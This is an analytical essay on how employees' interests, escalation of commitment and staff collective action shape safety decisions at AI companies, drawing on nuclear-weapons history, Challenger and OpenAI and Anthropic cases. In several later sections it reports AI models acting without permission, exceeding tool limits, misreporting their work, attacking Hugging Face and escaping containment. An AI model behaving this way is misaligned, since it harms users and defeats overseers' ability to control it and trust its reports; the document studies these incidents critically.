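Sleesman and colleagues also concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to social and structural causes. Those causes matter a great deal in a company, where a manager whose future depends on avoiding visible failures may sensibly keep a bad project alive until it recovers, even if the company would do better to close it. Armstrong and colleagues make this point, citing work by Frederick Fox and Staw in which administrators with insecure positions were more committed to a previous course of action. Training people in that position to recognise bias would not help much, because persisting may be a rational way to protect their careers.

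Persistence can also improve a person's reputation. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) described a chief executive who had completed 90 per cent of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Readers judged the executive more honest and well-meaning for finishing the product than for abandoning it. In a second experiment, participants entrusted 29 per cent more money to a person who had chosen to finish. In a third, people who chose to finish also returned somewhat more money, so the trust had some basis. But they were no more likely to persist when others could see their choice, so the experiments do not show that people persist in order to impress. A laboratory head who cancels a model could lose trust even if cancelling was right. The same preference for consistency could help safety if a leader has publicly promised to stop at a certain danger level.

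Being close to finishing a project is another reason people continue it. Garland and Conlon (1998) studied experienced bank managers and two groups of students, and found that their willingness to invest depended on how close a project was to completion. They found no sign that money already spent had its usual effect. They suggest that finishing gradually becomes a goal in itself.

A large training run creates this pressure even among people who reason well. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and a warning sign appears after the company has spent $900 million. Finishing costs only another $100 million, so continuing is a much better bargain than starting was, but the danger the finished model would pose to the public has not fallen. A warning therefore has to be stronger to stop a run near its end than to prevent it from starting, which is a good reason to set the conditions for stopping before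 the run begins.

A common remedy is to have someone who did not make the original choice decide whether to continue. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* and found conditional support for it. The advice would be hard to apply at Anthropic, where the chief executive both leads the capability programme and helps judge its risks.

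### Bias that professionals do not notice

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2006) examined another way that interests affect judgement. An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the fee and may hire someone else next year. Moore and colleagues argue that most of the damage comes from auditors who believe they are being objective, and that auditors rarely approve a figure they know is false.

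Moore and colleagues argue that people accept a claim they want to be true if the evidence permits it, but accept an unwelcome one only when the evidence compels them to. An auditor who wants to keep a client will therefore accept a doubtful figure a little too easily. The next year, that figure is the starting point, and objecting to a slightly worse one would mean admitting that the earlier approval was a mistake. They call this gradual process "moral seduction". Escalation of commitment is part of it, because each approval gives the auditor another decision to defend.

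The paper is a theoretical argument, but some experiments support it. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 per cent more likely to judge that its accounts followed the rules. The auditors had no real client to lose, so taking a side seems to have been enough to bias their judgement.

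*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports experiments in which people responsible for a failing investment searched for information as evenly as people who were not responsible. But when evaluating what they had found, those responsible favoured information that supported further investment, which partly explained why they invested more. People can check fairly easily that they have collected evidence on both sides, but it is much harder for them to notice that they have read half of it more critically. A safety team could therefore record every objection and still give the objections too little weight.

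If Moore and colleagues are right, fines and appeals to integrity will do little, because they influence people who know they are choosing between honesty and gain. Moore and colleagues prefer to remove the interest itself, for instance by making companies change auditors at fixed intervals. But looking at actual audits, James Myers, Linda Myers and Thomas Omer (2003) found that companies with longer-serving auditors tended to report higher-quality earnings, perhaps because an auditor needs years to understand a complicated business. Companies may also keep auditors longer when their accounts are in good order, so the finding isn't conclusive, but it suggests that replacing experienced assessors with new ones has drawbacks. AI companies would face the same trade-off.

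### Doubters who leave

A company's collective judgement can change even if no employee changes their mind. At a hypothetical AI company with 100 employees, 40 doubt that the programme is safe enough to continue at its present speed. Each year, 20 per cent of the doubters and 5 per cent of everyone else leave, and the company does not replace them.

| | Doubters | Others | Doubters as a share of staff |
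|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 60.0 | 40% |
| After one year | 32.0 | 57.0 | 36% |
| After two years | 25.6 | 54.2 | 32% |
| After three years | 20.5 | 51.4 | 28% |

In general, after *t* years

doubters' share = 40 × 0.8^t ÷ (40 × 0.8^t + 60 × 0.95^t).

An outsider who surveyed the staff at the start and again after three years might conclude that the evidence had reassured them. The effect on small groups is larger. If the company picked five people at random to review a model, the chance that none of them were doubters would rise from about one in fourteen to about one in six.

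Real AI companies hire quickly, and hiring can easily outweigh departures. If the company grew to 200 people over the same three years and 40 per cent of its recruits were doubters, the doubters' share would recover to about 36 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the recruits were doubters, it would fall to about 23 per cent. Whether the doubters' share rises or falls also depends on who is unhappy. At a cautious company, people who want to move faster might leave for a rival. If the two departure rates were swapped, doubters would make up 53 per cent of the staff after three years.

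Doubters who leave a company may be right, or they may have misread the evidence. Either way, the company loses their objections, and the people who remain have fewer colleagues who would notice an error in the case for going ahead. A doubter who considers resigning therefore faces a dilemma, because leaving may draw attention to a danger but also makes the remaining doubters more likely to lose the next internal argument.

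### The weapons laboratories

The closest historical precedent is the American nuclear weapons programme. Its scientists built a dangerous technology, advised on whether to develop it further, and depended on the programme for their work. Because they did not own shares in it, their history helps show how careers, reputations and convictions can influence people who have no large financial stake.

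The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942, wanted an urgent programme to build one. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, supported him and lobbied officials and members of Congress in Washington. Teller stood to see his own idea built, and Lawrence hoped his laboratory would get new work producing material for the weapon. Both also sincerely feared the Soviet Union, and no document could show how much each motive influenced them.

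The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the eight members present unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them thought the United States should never build it, because it might be used to destroy whole populations. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to link American restraint to a pledge by other countries. The commissioners agreed with the committee by three votes to two, but President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead.

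This episode shows that people who build weapons do not always want more of them, since several of the committee's members had led the wartime project that produced the atomic bomb. They also had a stake in the decision, because a hydrogen bomb would have competed for scientists and reactor time with the fission weapons they favoured. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. He later described the subtler pull of an appealing design, telling a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

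Oppenheimer lost his security clearance as a result of the same hearing, at which Teller testified against him. Opponents of the weapon lost influence partly because the government excluded one of the most prominent of them. Supporters had gained an institution in 1952, when the Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Teller and Lawrence had campaigned for the laboratory, and its staff's careers depended on designing new warheads.

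The laboratories then spent decades resisting bans on nuclear tests. In 1957 Lawrence and Teller told President Eisenhower that further testing could produce bombs with almost no radioactive fallout. Eisenhower hesitated, but suspended tests the following year. Teller testified in 1963 against the treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, while Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it. In 1978 the directors of both laboratories told President Carter that a complete ban would make it impossible to be sure that old warheads still worked. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later claimed they had changed Carter's mind. Bradbury, by then retired, and two other weapons experts wrote to Carter that inspection and remanufacture could keep the warheads reliable.

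Bradbury's retirement cannot fully explain the disagreement. He no longer had a laboratory to protect, but he had supported the 1963 treaty while still in office. The laboratories' directors eventually accepted a complete ban in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration promised a large programme of computer simulation and experiments to maintain the warheads. The promise protected the laboratories' budgets and also answered their technical objection, so either could explain why the directors accepted the ban.

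Some insiders came to believe that scientists had driven the arms race. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, argued in *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982) that new weapons usually began with laboratory technicians, who persuaded the military that it needed them. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, made a similar case in *Race to Oblivion* (1970). He thought the United States had started most rounds of the race, and that the race's promoters acted from patriotism, fear, opportunism and a wish to go along with the group. Both men knew the system from within, and neither gained anything obvious by criticising it. But as scientists they may have overestimated the importance of scientists, and both had taken sides in the arguments they described.

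Matthew Evangelista tested the claim more systematically in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), which compares how the two superpowers developed new weapons, especially small battlefield nuclear weapons. In the United States, researchers typically proposed a weapon, found allies in the armed forces and Congress, and waited for a foreign threat to strengthen their case. Senior politicians then approved it. The Soviet system was too secretive and centralised for researchers to campaign this way, and programmes usually began when leaders reacted to something the Americans had done.

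Evangelista's comparison narrows Zuckerman's claim. If technical enthusiasm were enough to drive an arms race, it should have done so in Moscow too. Scientists had the most influence where they could start projects and seek their own supporters. American laboratories may still have influenced Soviet decisions indirectly, because Soviet leaders were responding partly to weapons that American researchers had promoted.

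Many historians reply that rivalry between states mattered more. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was working on it in 1948, well before Truman's decision to build the American one. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. Truman had the support of his military chiefs and influential members of Congress, and he reportedly decided within minutes once his advisers confirmed that the Soviets could build the weapon. Politicians could also overrule scientists, as Kennedy did when he concluded the 1963 test ban treaty against Teller's advice.

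This reply is persuasive on why the United States built a hydrogen bomb at all, but weaker on timing. York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet move without serious danger, because it already had a large lead in fission weapons. On that view, rivalry made the weapon likely, while Teller and Lawrence helped to bring it sooner and under worse conditions for an agreement. The claim depends on events that never happened, but even influence over timing alone would matter, since much of the dispute about AI safety concerns speed.

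The historians' reply is less comforting for AI, where the comparison is imperfect. Lawrence had to persuade a president who answered to voters and had other advisers, whereas an AI executive can usually decide to train a larger model without asking any politician. The executive is also one of the programme's builders, and competition between companies may push in the same direction as competition between states.

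### Evidence from AI companies

Selection has the best direct evidence, but even that is thin. Several researchers have resigned from AI companies and said publicly that they had lost confidence in how their employer handled risk, so some doubters leave. Nobody has shown that doubters leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, which the arithmetic requires. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years. That implies annual losses of around 11 per cent, the same as in the first year of the invented example, but the estimate doesn't cover what the leavers believed. Recruitment may also have the opposite effect. Amodei's statement that many of Anthropic's staff came because of its responsible practices suggests that a reputation for caution attracts cautious people, although they may also arrive with unusual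 trust in the company.

The only evidence that escalation of commitment occurs in AI companies is by analogy with other settings. An AI company that continues after a warning may be defending an earlier choice, but it may also have good evidence that the warning was false. Some decisions are evidence against escalation. Amodei, for example, postponed the training of his company's next frontier model although he had strong reasons to defend its schedule. One delay cannot show how often leaders persist when they should stop, but it does show that a leader responsible for a programme can still change course.

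The case for unconscious bias also rests on analogy, though the conditions for it are present. Moore and colleagues describe an ambiguous question and a judge with a stake in the answer. Anthropic says its judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 was partly subjective, and its own staff made it. These conditions do not show that the judgement was wrong.

A company could test for this bias at modest cost by removing the model's name and release date from a set of test results, then asking both the people who built the model and staff from unrelated teams to rate the danger. If the builders consistently gave lower ratings, the cause could be their interest in the model or their better knowledge of it. Later incidents would help show which, because the builders' ratings should prove more accurate if they came from better knowledge and too low if they came from bias.

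## Where staff influence enters a safety decision

A biased judgement can change a release only where the company's rules leave room for judgement, and most leave a good deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. The scores assess written frameworks rather than behaviour, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, but they suggest how far an employee could influence a decision without breaking a rule.

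Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in six weeks. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can carry out a certain cyberattack from start to finish, and those safeguards would take three months to build. A manager wants to launch on time, perhaps because they own shares in the company, hope for a promotion or are proud of the model.

| Point in the decision | What the manager can do within the rules | Record that would let an outsider check |
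|---|---|---|
| Choice and effort of tests | Choose fewer or easier tests, or put little work into drawing out the model's abilities | A test plan that predates the first result |
| Time | Set the launch date first and fit the testing into what remains | The dates when testers received the final model and finished work |
| Ambiguous result | Call a success a fluke or blame the test | The testers' own reading, before they discuss it with the builders |
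| Burden of proof | Ask the doubters to show that the model is dangerous | A written rule for unclear results |
| Exception | Approve the launch on condition that fixes follow | The approver's name and reasons, and a deadline for the fixes |
| Framework | Move the threshold or drop the category | A marked-up copy of the old text, with reasons |

### Tests, computing power and time

The manager can influence the result without falsifying anything. If the model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts at the attack, 100 attempts have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one success, but 25 attempts have only a 40 per cent chance. Better tools and instructions that tripled the model's success rate would raise the chance with 25 attempts to 79 per cent. The manager may have an honest reason to settle for 25 attempts with poor tools, such as saving computing power. If all 25 fail, the manager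 could truthfully report that the model had failed to carry out the attack.

The dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team was also about computing power, although the team needed it for research rather than for testing one model. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) that, according to about half a dozen unnamed sources, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the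 team's requests and the team never came close to receiving 20 per cent.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. No public record shows how much computing power the team received, so the size of the shortfall remains an allegation. Kahn's sources also said nobody had told the team how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. Executives could therefore refuse almost every early request and still believe they were keeping the promise.

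Competition explains the refusals at least as well as share ownership does, because the chips the team wanted could also be used to train and run products for customers. Leike had his own interests, since the head of a research team gains from a bigger budget, and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. Kahn's sources support Leike's complaint, but some of them may have shared his interests.

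The best-known case of pressure on testing time is OpenAI's launch of its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers finished in one week. One unnamed source told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

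An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough but that the schedule had been squeezed. Deepa Seetharaman later reported in the Wall Street Journal that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event. According to her sources, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, published that August, rated the risk from persuasion as "medium", a level at which the company's framework allowed release.

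Leaders pressed for GPT-4o's launch date, and some safety staff wanted more time. Google's conference explains the timing well, and no public evidence links it to anyone's shares. The case is troubling even if GPT-4o was safe, because once a company has announced a date, a tester who wants another week has to justify moving it.

### Who has to prove what

In the invented example, the model carries out the attack once in 25 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.1 to 20 per cent. The tester thinks the model has crossed the threshold, while the manager thinks it got lucky or found a hint in the instructions. Both readings are reasonable, so the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. The company will delay the launch if it requires proof that a model is safe before launching it, but will go ahead if it requires proof of danger before delaying.

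The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is the classic example of a switch from one rule to the other. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next day's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA. They were worried that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would be stiff in the cold and slow to seal a gap. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on the coldest earlier flight, when the joint was at 53 °F (12 °C), and Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below that temperature.

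Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The Thiokol staff left the call to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, approved the launch without giving the other engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

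Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but that evening they had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Lund similarly said they had looked for a way to prove that the boosters would fail and had not found one.

The engineers' evidence was ambiguous, because gas had also leaked on a warm flight. The pattern became clear when the commission later added the flights without damage, which the engineers had left out of their comparison. All four flights with joints at 63 °F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66 °F or above. The engineers needed this analysis that same night only because the usual rule had been reversed. Under the usual rule, their doubts would have been enough to delay the launch.

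The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol was negotiating its next booster contract with NASA at the time, but there is no evidence that Mason or Lund expected a personal reward. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers followed their organisations' rules and did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. In her account, they had gradually come to see O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. If she is right, honest managers are not enough to prevent such a reversal, and a company also has to decide in advance what it will do when a result is unclear.

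Some AI developers now use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as part of a process introduced after agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. OpenAI writes that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, but doesn't say that this is required.

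### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it had shelved the model after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the safety team found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model had also improved at keeping up its effort when a task became difficult. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off between safety and other qualities.

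A manager with a stake in the release could have presented these mixed results as progress. Personal interest and competition both favoured a release, since OpenAI's staff held shares and Anthropic had launched a strong new model, Claude Opus 5.5, less than a week earlier. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, researchers raised the concerns during testing. No public account describes anyone inside the company pressing for release, though such an argument could easily have stayed private. Among these cases, this is the best evidence that safety staff can prevail against financial incentives.

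The example has limits because OpenAI also had self-interested reasons for caution. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. California's attorney general had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack that same month, so another incident could have been very expensive. OpenAI also gave up little by holding back, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it in later releases.

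The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

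That weakness resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, though it may well have been milder. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting it. But without a published standard for honest reporting, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the bar that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI lowered it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision to hold the model back but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

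### Exceptions and rewritten rules

Even if a model clearly crosses a threshold, the manager in the example can seek an exception, and some frameworks provide for one in advance. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so that a careless launch by one company could give the others a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

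The manager can also try to change the framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, California law provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But a company can avoid a violation by changing the text first. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped using its Preparedness Framework to track persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had received its highest risk rating. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would focus on risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These reasons are coherent, since the harm from persuasive AI may well build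 up slowly. There is no public evidence that the people who had launched GPT-4o asked for the change, but after it a high persuasion score could no longer block a release under the framework.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further, removing the promise to pause development when safeguards were not ready. The company no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

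Several insiders defended the change. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. A personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers made no similar commitments. Its author concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

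In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accuses the company of breaking promises that people had relied on, and names Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, as an advocate of the policy change. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Two known supporters of the change, Kaplan and Karnofsky, therefore had some of the largest financial interests in the company, either directly or through a spouse.

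Anthropic also made its partly subjective judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 that same month, so the old rule might soon have forced a costly pause. Someone with a stake in the outcome would most want to change the rule at that point, but that is also when a company would discover that it could not apply the rule with confidence.

On the public evidence, competition is the better explanation. It is the reason Anthropic gave, and the new terms depend on what competitors do. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently voiced a similar concern about slowing down alone. But competition and personal interest are hard to separate here. A founder who believes pausing alone would help nobody also avoids losing billions of dollars by acting on that belief. An internal record of the debate might show whether people with smaller stakes reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic has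 not published one.

Whatever the motive, the rewrite left more to the judgment of the executives who interpret the policy. Under the old policy, an outsider could at least ask whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether the required safeguards existed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the executives have since used their discretion to delay the next training run, and may extend the delay if they are not satisfied with progress on safety. They can also end the delay whenever they judge that the work is done.

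Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of its safety policy, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the safety goals that the company has completed or altered. These records show what changed and the company's reasons, but not who argued for or against each change.

### Why internal use is harder to check

Internal use of an unfinished model may begin gradually, as one team after another gets access, whereas a release has a date, a published safety report and customers who soon discover faults. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's staff widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of development.

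Staff may have a lot to gain from early access. Anthropic has said employees using a preview version of Mythos reported an average fourfold gain in productivity, though the company's figure may be too high.

Current rules give outsiders only a partial view of how AI companies use their models internally. California requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to describe how they have used a model, including to build or test other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use a company must provide, so the company's staff largely decide what the authorities learn.

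Even the basic facts of a decision can be unclear from outside. When Anthropic announced its delay in November 2026, Eadicicco described it as a pause in the general release of new models, while Nolan described it as a delay in training. The difference matters because a company can stop releasing models and still use them to build better ones. Amodei has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days, perhaps because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.

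Safety failures may occur before a release, as California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also claims that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it.

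No court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He said that OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint attributes the failures to the company's culture, but these allegations are not evidence that any particular employee put shares or a career ahead of safety, since competition could have produced the same haste.

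OpenAI has also stopped internal work after a warning. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training got around the barriers meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. No release date forced OpenAI to make a decision, but the public knows about the incident mainly because the company chose to publish an account.

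Outside access can reveal problems that a company's own staff have missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its internal models and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose who may use an internal model, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Under their proposal, companies would send sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors and publish only summaries. A fall in the share of changes reviewed by humans would show that a company had given its models more freedom, even if nobody had recorded that as a safety decision.

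## Staff acting together, for speed and for restraint

Employees of an AI company know much that the company does not publish. Few of them can change a decision alone, but they have more influence as a group. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Since then, groups of AI staff have mostly asked for restraint, and it is much harder to show that they succeeded.

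### When a threat to leave works

A threat to resign can sway a board when many employees would leave, another employer would hire them, and the company could not quickly replace them. This power does not come from the votes attached to employees' shares.

The damage grows much faster than the number of people who leave. A board can withstand the loss of a few specialists but can lose the whole programme if nearly all of them go. Suppose ten engineers know how to run a company's training system, and the company needs at least three of them to run it. If each has a 20 per cent chance of leaving, the chance that fewer than three will remain is below one in 10,000. If each has a 50 per cent chance of leaving, the chance of having too few rises to about 5 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it rises to 93 per cent.

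An offer from another employer makes the threat to resign together believable. People who resign alone lose their salary and unvested shares and have to start again with new colleagues. If a rival offers to hire the whole group at the same pay, they lose much less and can carry on with the same work. The board then has to take the threat seriously even if most of the staff would hate to carry it out. The board is also under time pressure, because recruiting and training replacements takes months, while customers and investors may leave within days.

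Signing a joint threat becomes safer as the list grows, since a company can punish ten people but not 700. At some point, refusing becomes riskier than signing, because those who refused will stand out if the campaign succeeds. Support can therefore rise quickly, and the final count may overstate how strongly people feel.

These conditions are harder to meet for staff who want a slower programme. A competitor would gladly hire them to build its own models, but that would move the work without necessarily slowing it. If they left the field, they would lose both their pay and their influence.

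### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist.

On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted over malfeasance or over the company's finances, safety or security. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the press reported that the sale was in doubt.

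Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

The staff letter became public on Monday morning with about 500 names. By the end of the day, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. They said they might resign and join Microsoft unless all the directors stepped down and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though, as a director, he had voted to dismiss Altman.

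On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised OpenAI staff jobs with matching pay. That night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed. The tender offer later went ahead, valuing OpenAI at more than $80 billion according to the New York Times.

Of the staff actions described here, this one is the most likely to have changed a company's decision. Altman's investors had pressed the board all weekend, and the board had responded by appointing someone else. It gave way only after the staff threatened to leave. But the threat depended on Microsoft, and the investors kept up their own pressure, so the staff were only partly responsible for the outcome. They also did not get everything they asked for, since D'Angelo stayed and Altman did not immediately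 regain his board seat.

### Why they signed

Almost everyone had a financial reason to sign. Staff held equity that might have become worthless if the company collapsed, and the tender offer would have let them sell some of it for cash. That December, Kali Hays reported in Business Insider that staff did not much want to work at Microsoft. One employee told her that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars of equity were at stake.

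However, the prospect of selling shares soon cannot explain every signature. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff during 2023, so many signatories had joined less than a year earlier and probably had few vested shares to sell. They still had unvested shares and well-paid jobs to protect.

Loyalty is the most likely motive for the first resignations. Pachocki and the other two researchers left on Friday night, before anyone had written a letter or Microsoft had made an offer. Peer pressure became possible only later. Hays reported that colleagues phoned one another late at night to collect signatures, though others at the company denied that pressure could explain so many names in one night.

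Staff who believed in the mission also had a reason to sign. Many thought OpenAI was the best place to develop AI for the public's benefit, and the board seemed about to destroy the company. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit, that he had feared OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. This motive is hard to separate from the financial one, because staff with either would want to keep the company alive.

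The board strengthened all these motives by explaining so little. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The staff saw none of this evidence that weekend. They had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation nobody would explain. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

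The board's silence probably best explains why nearly all staff signed, because it affected everyone, whatever their shareholding or opinion of Altman. Money and peer pressure probably added names, but no published evidence shows how many. If money was the main motive, staff with large vested holdings should have signed earlier than recent recruits. A company with the list of signatures and its share records could check this.

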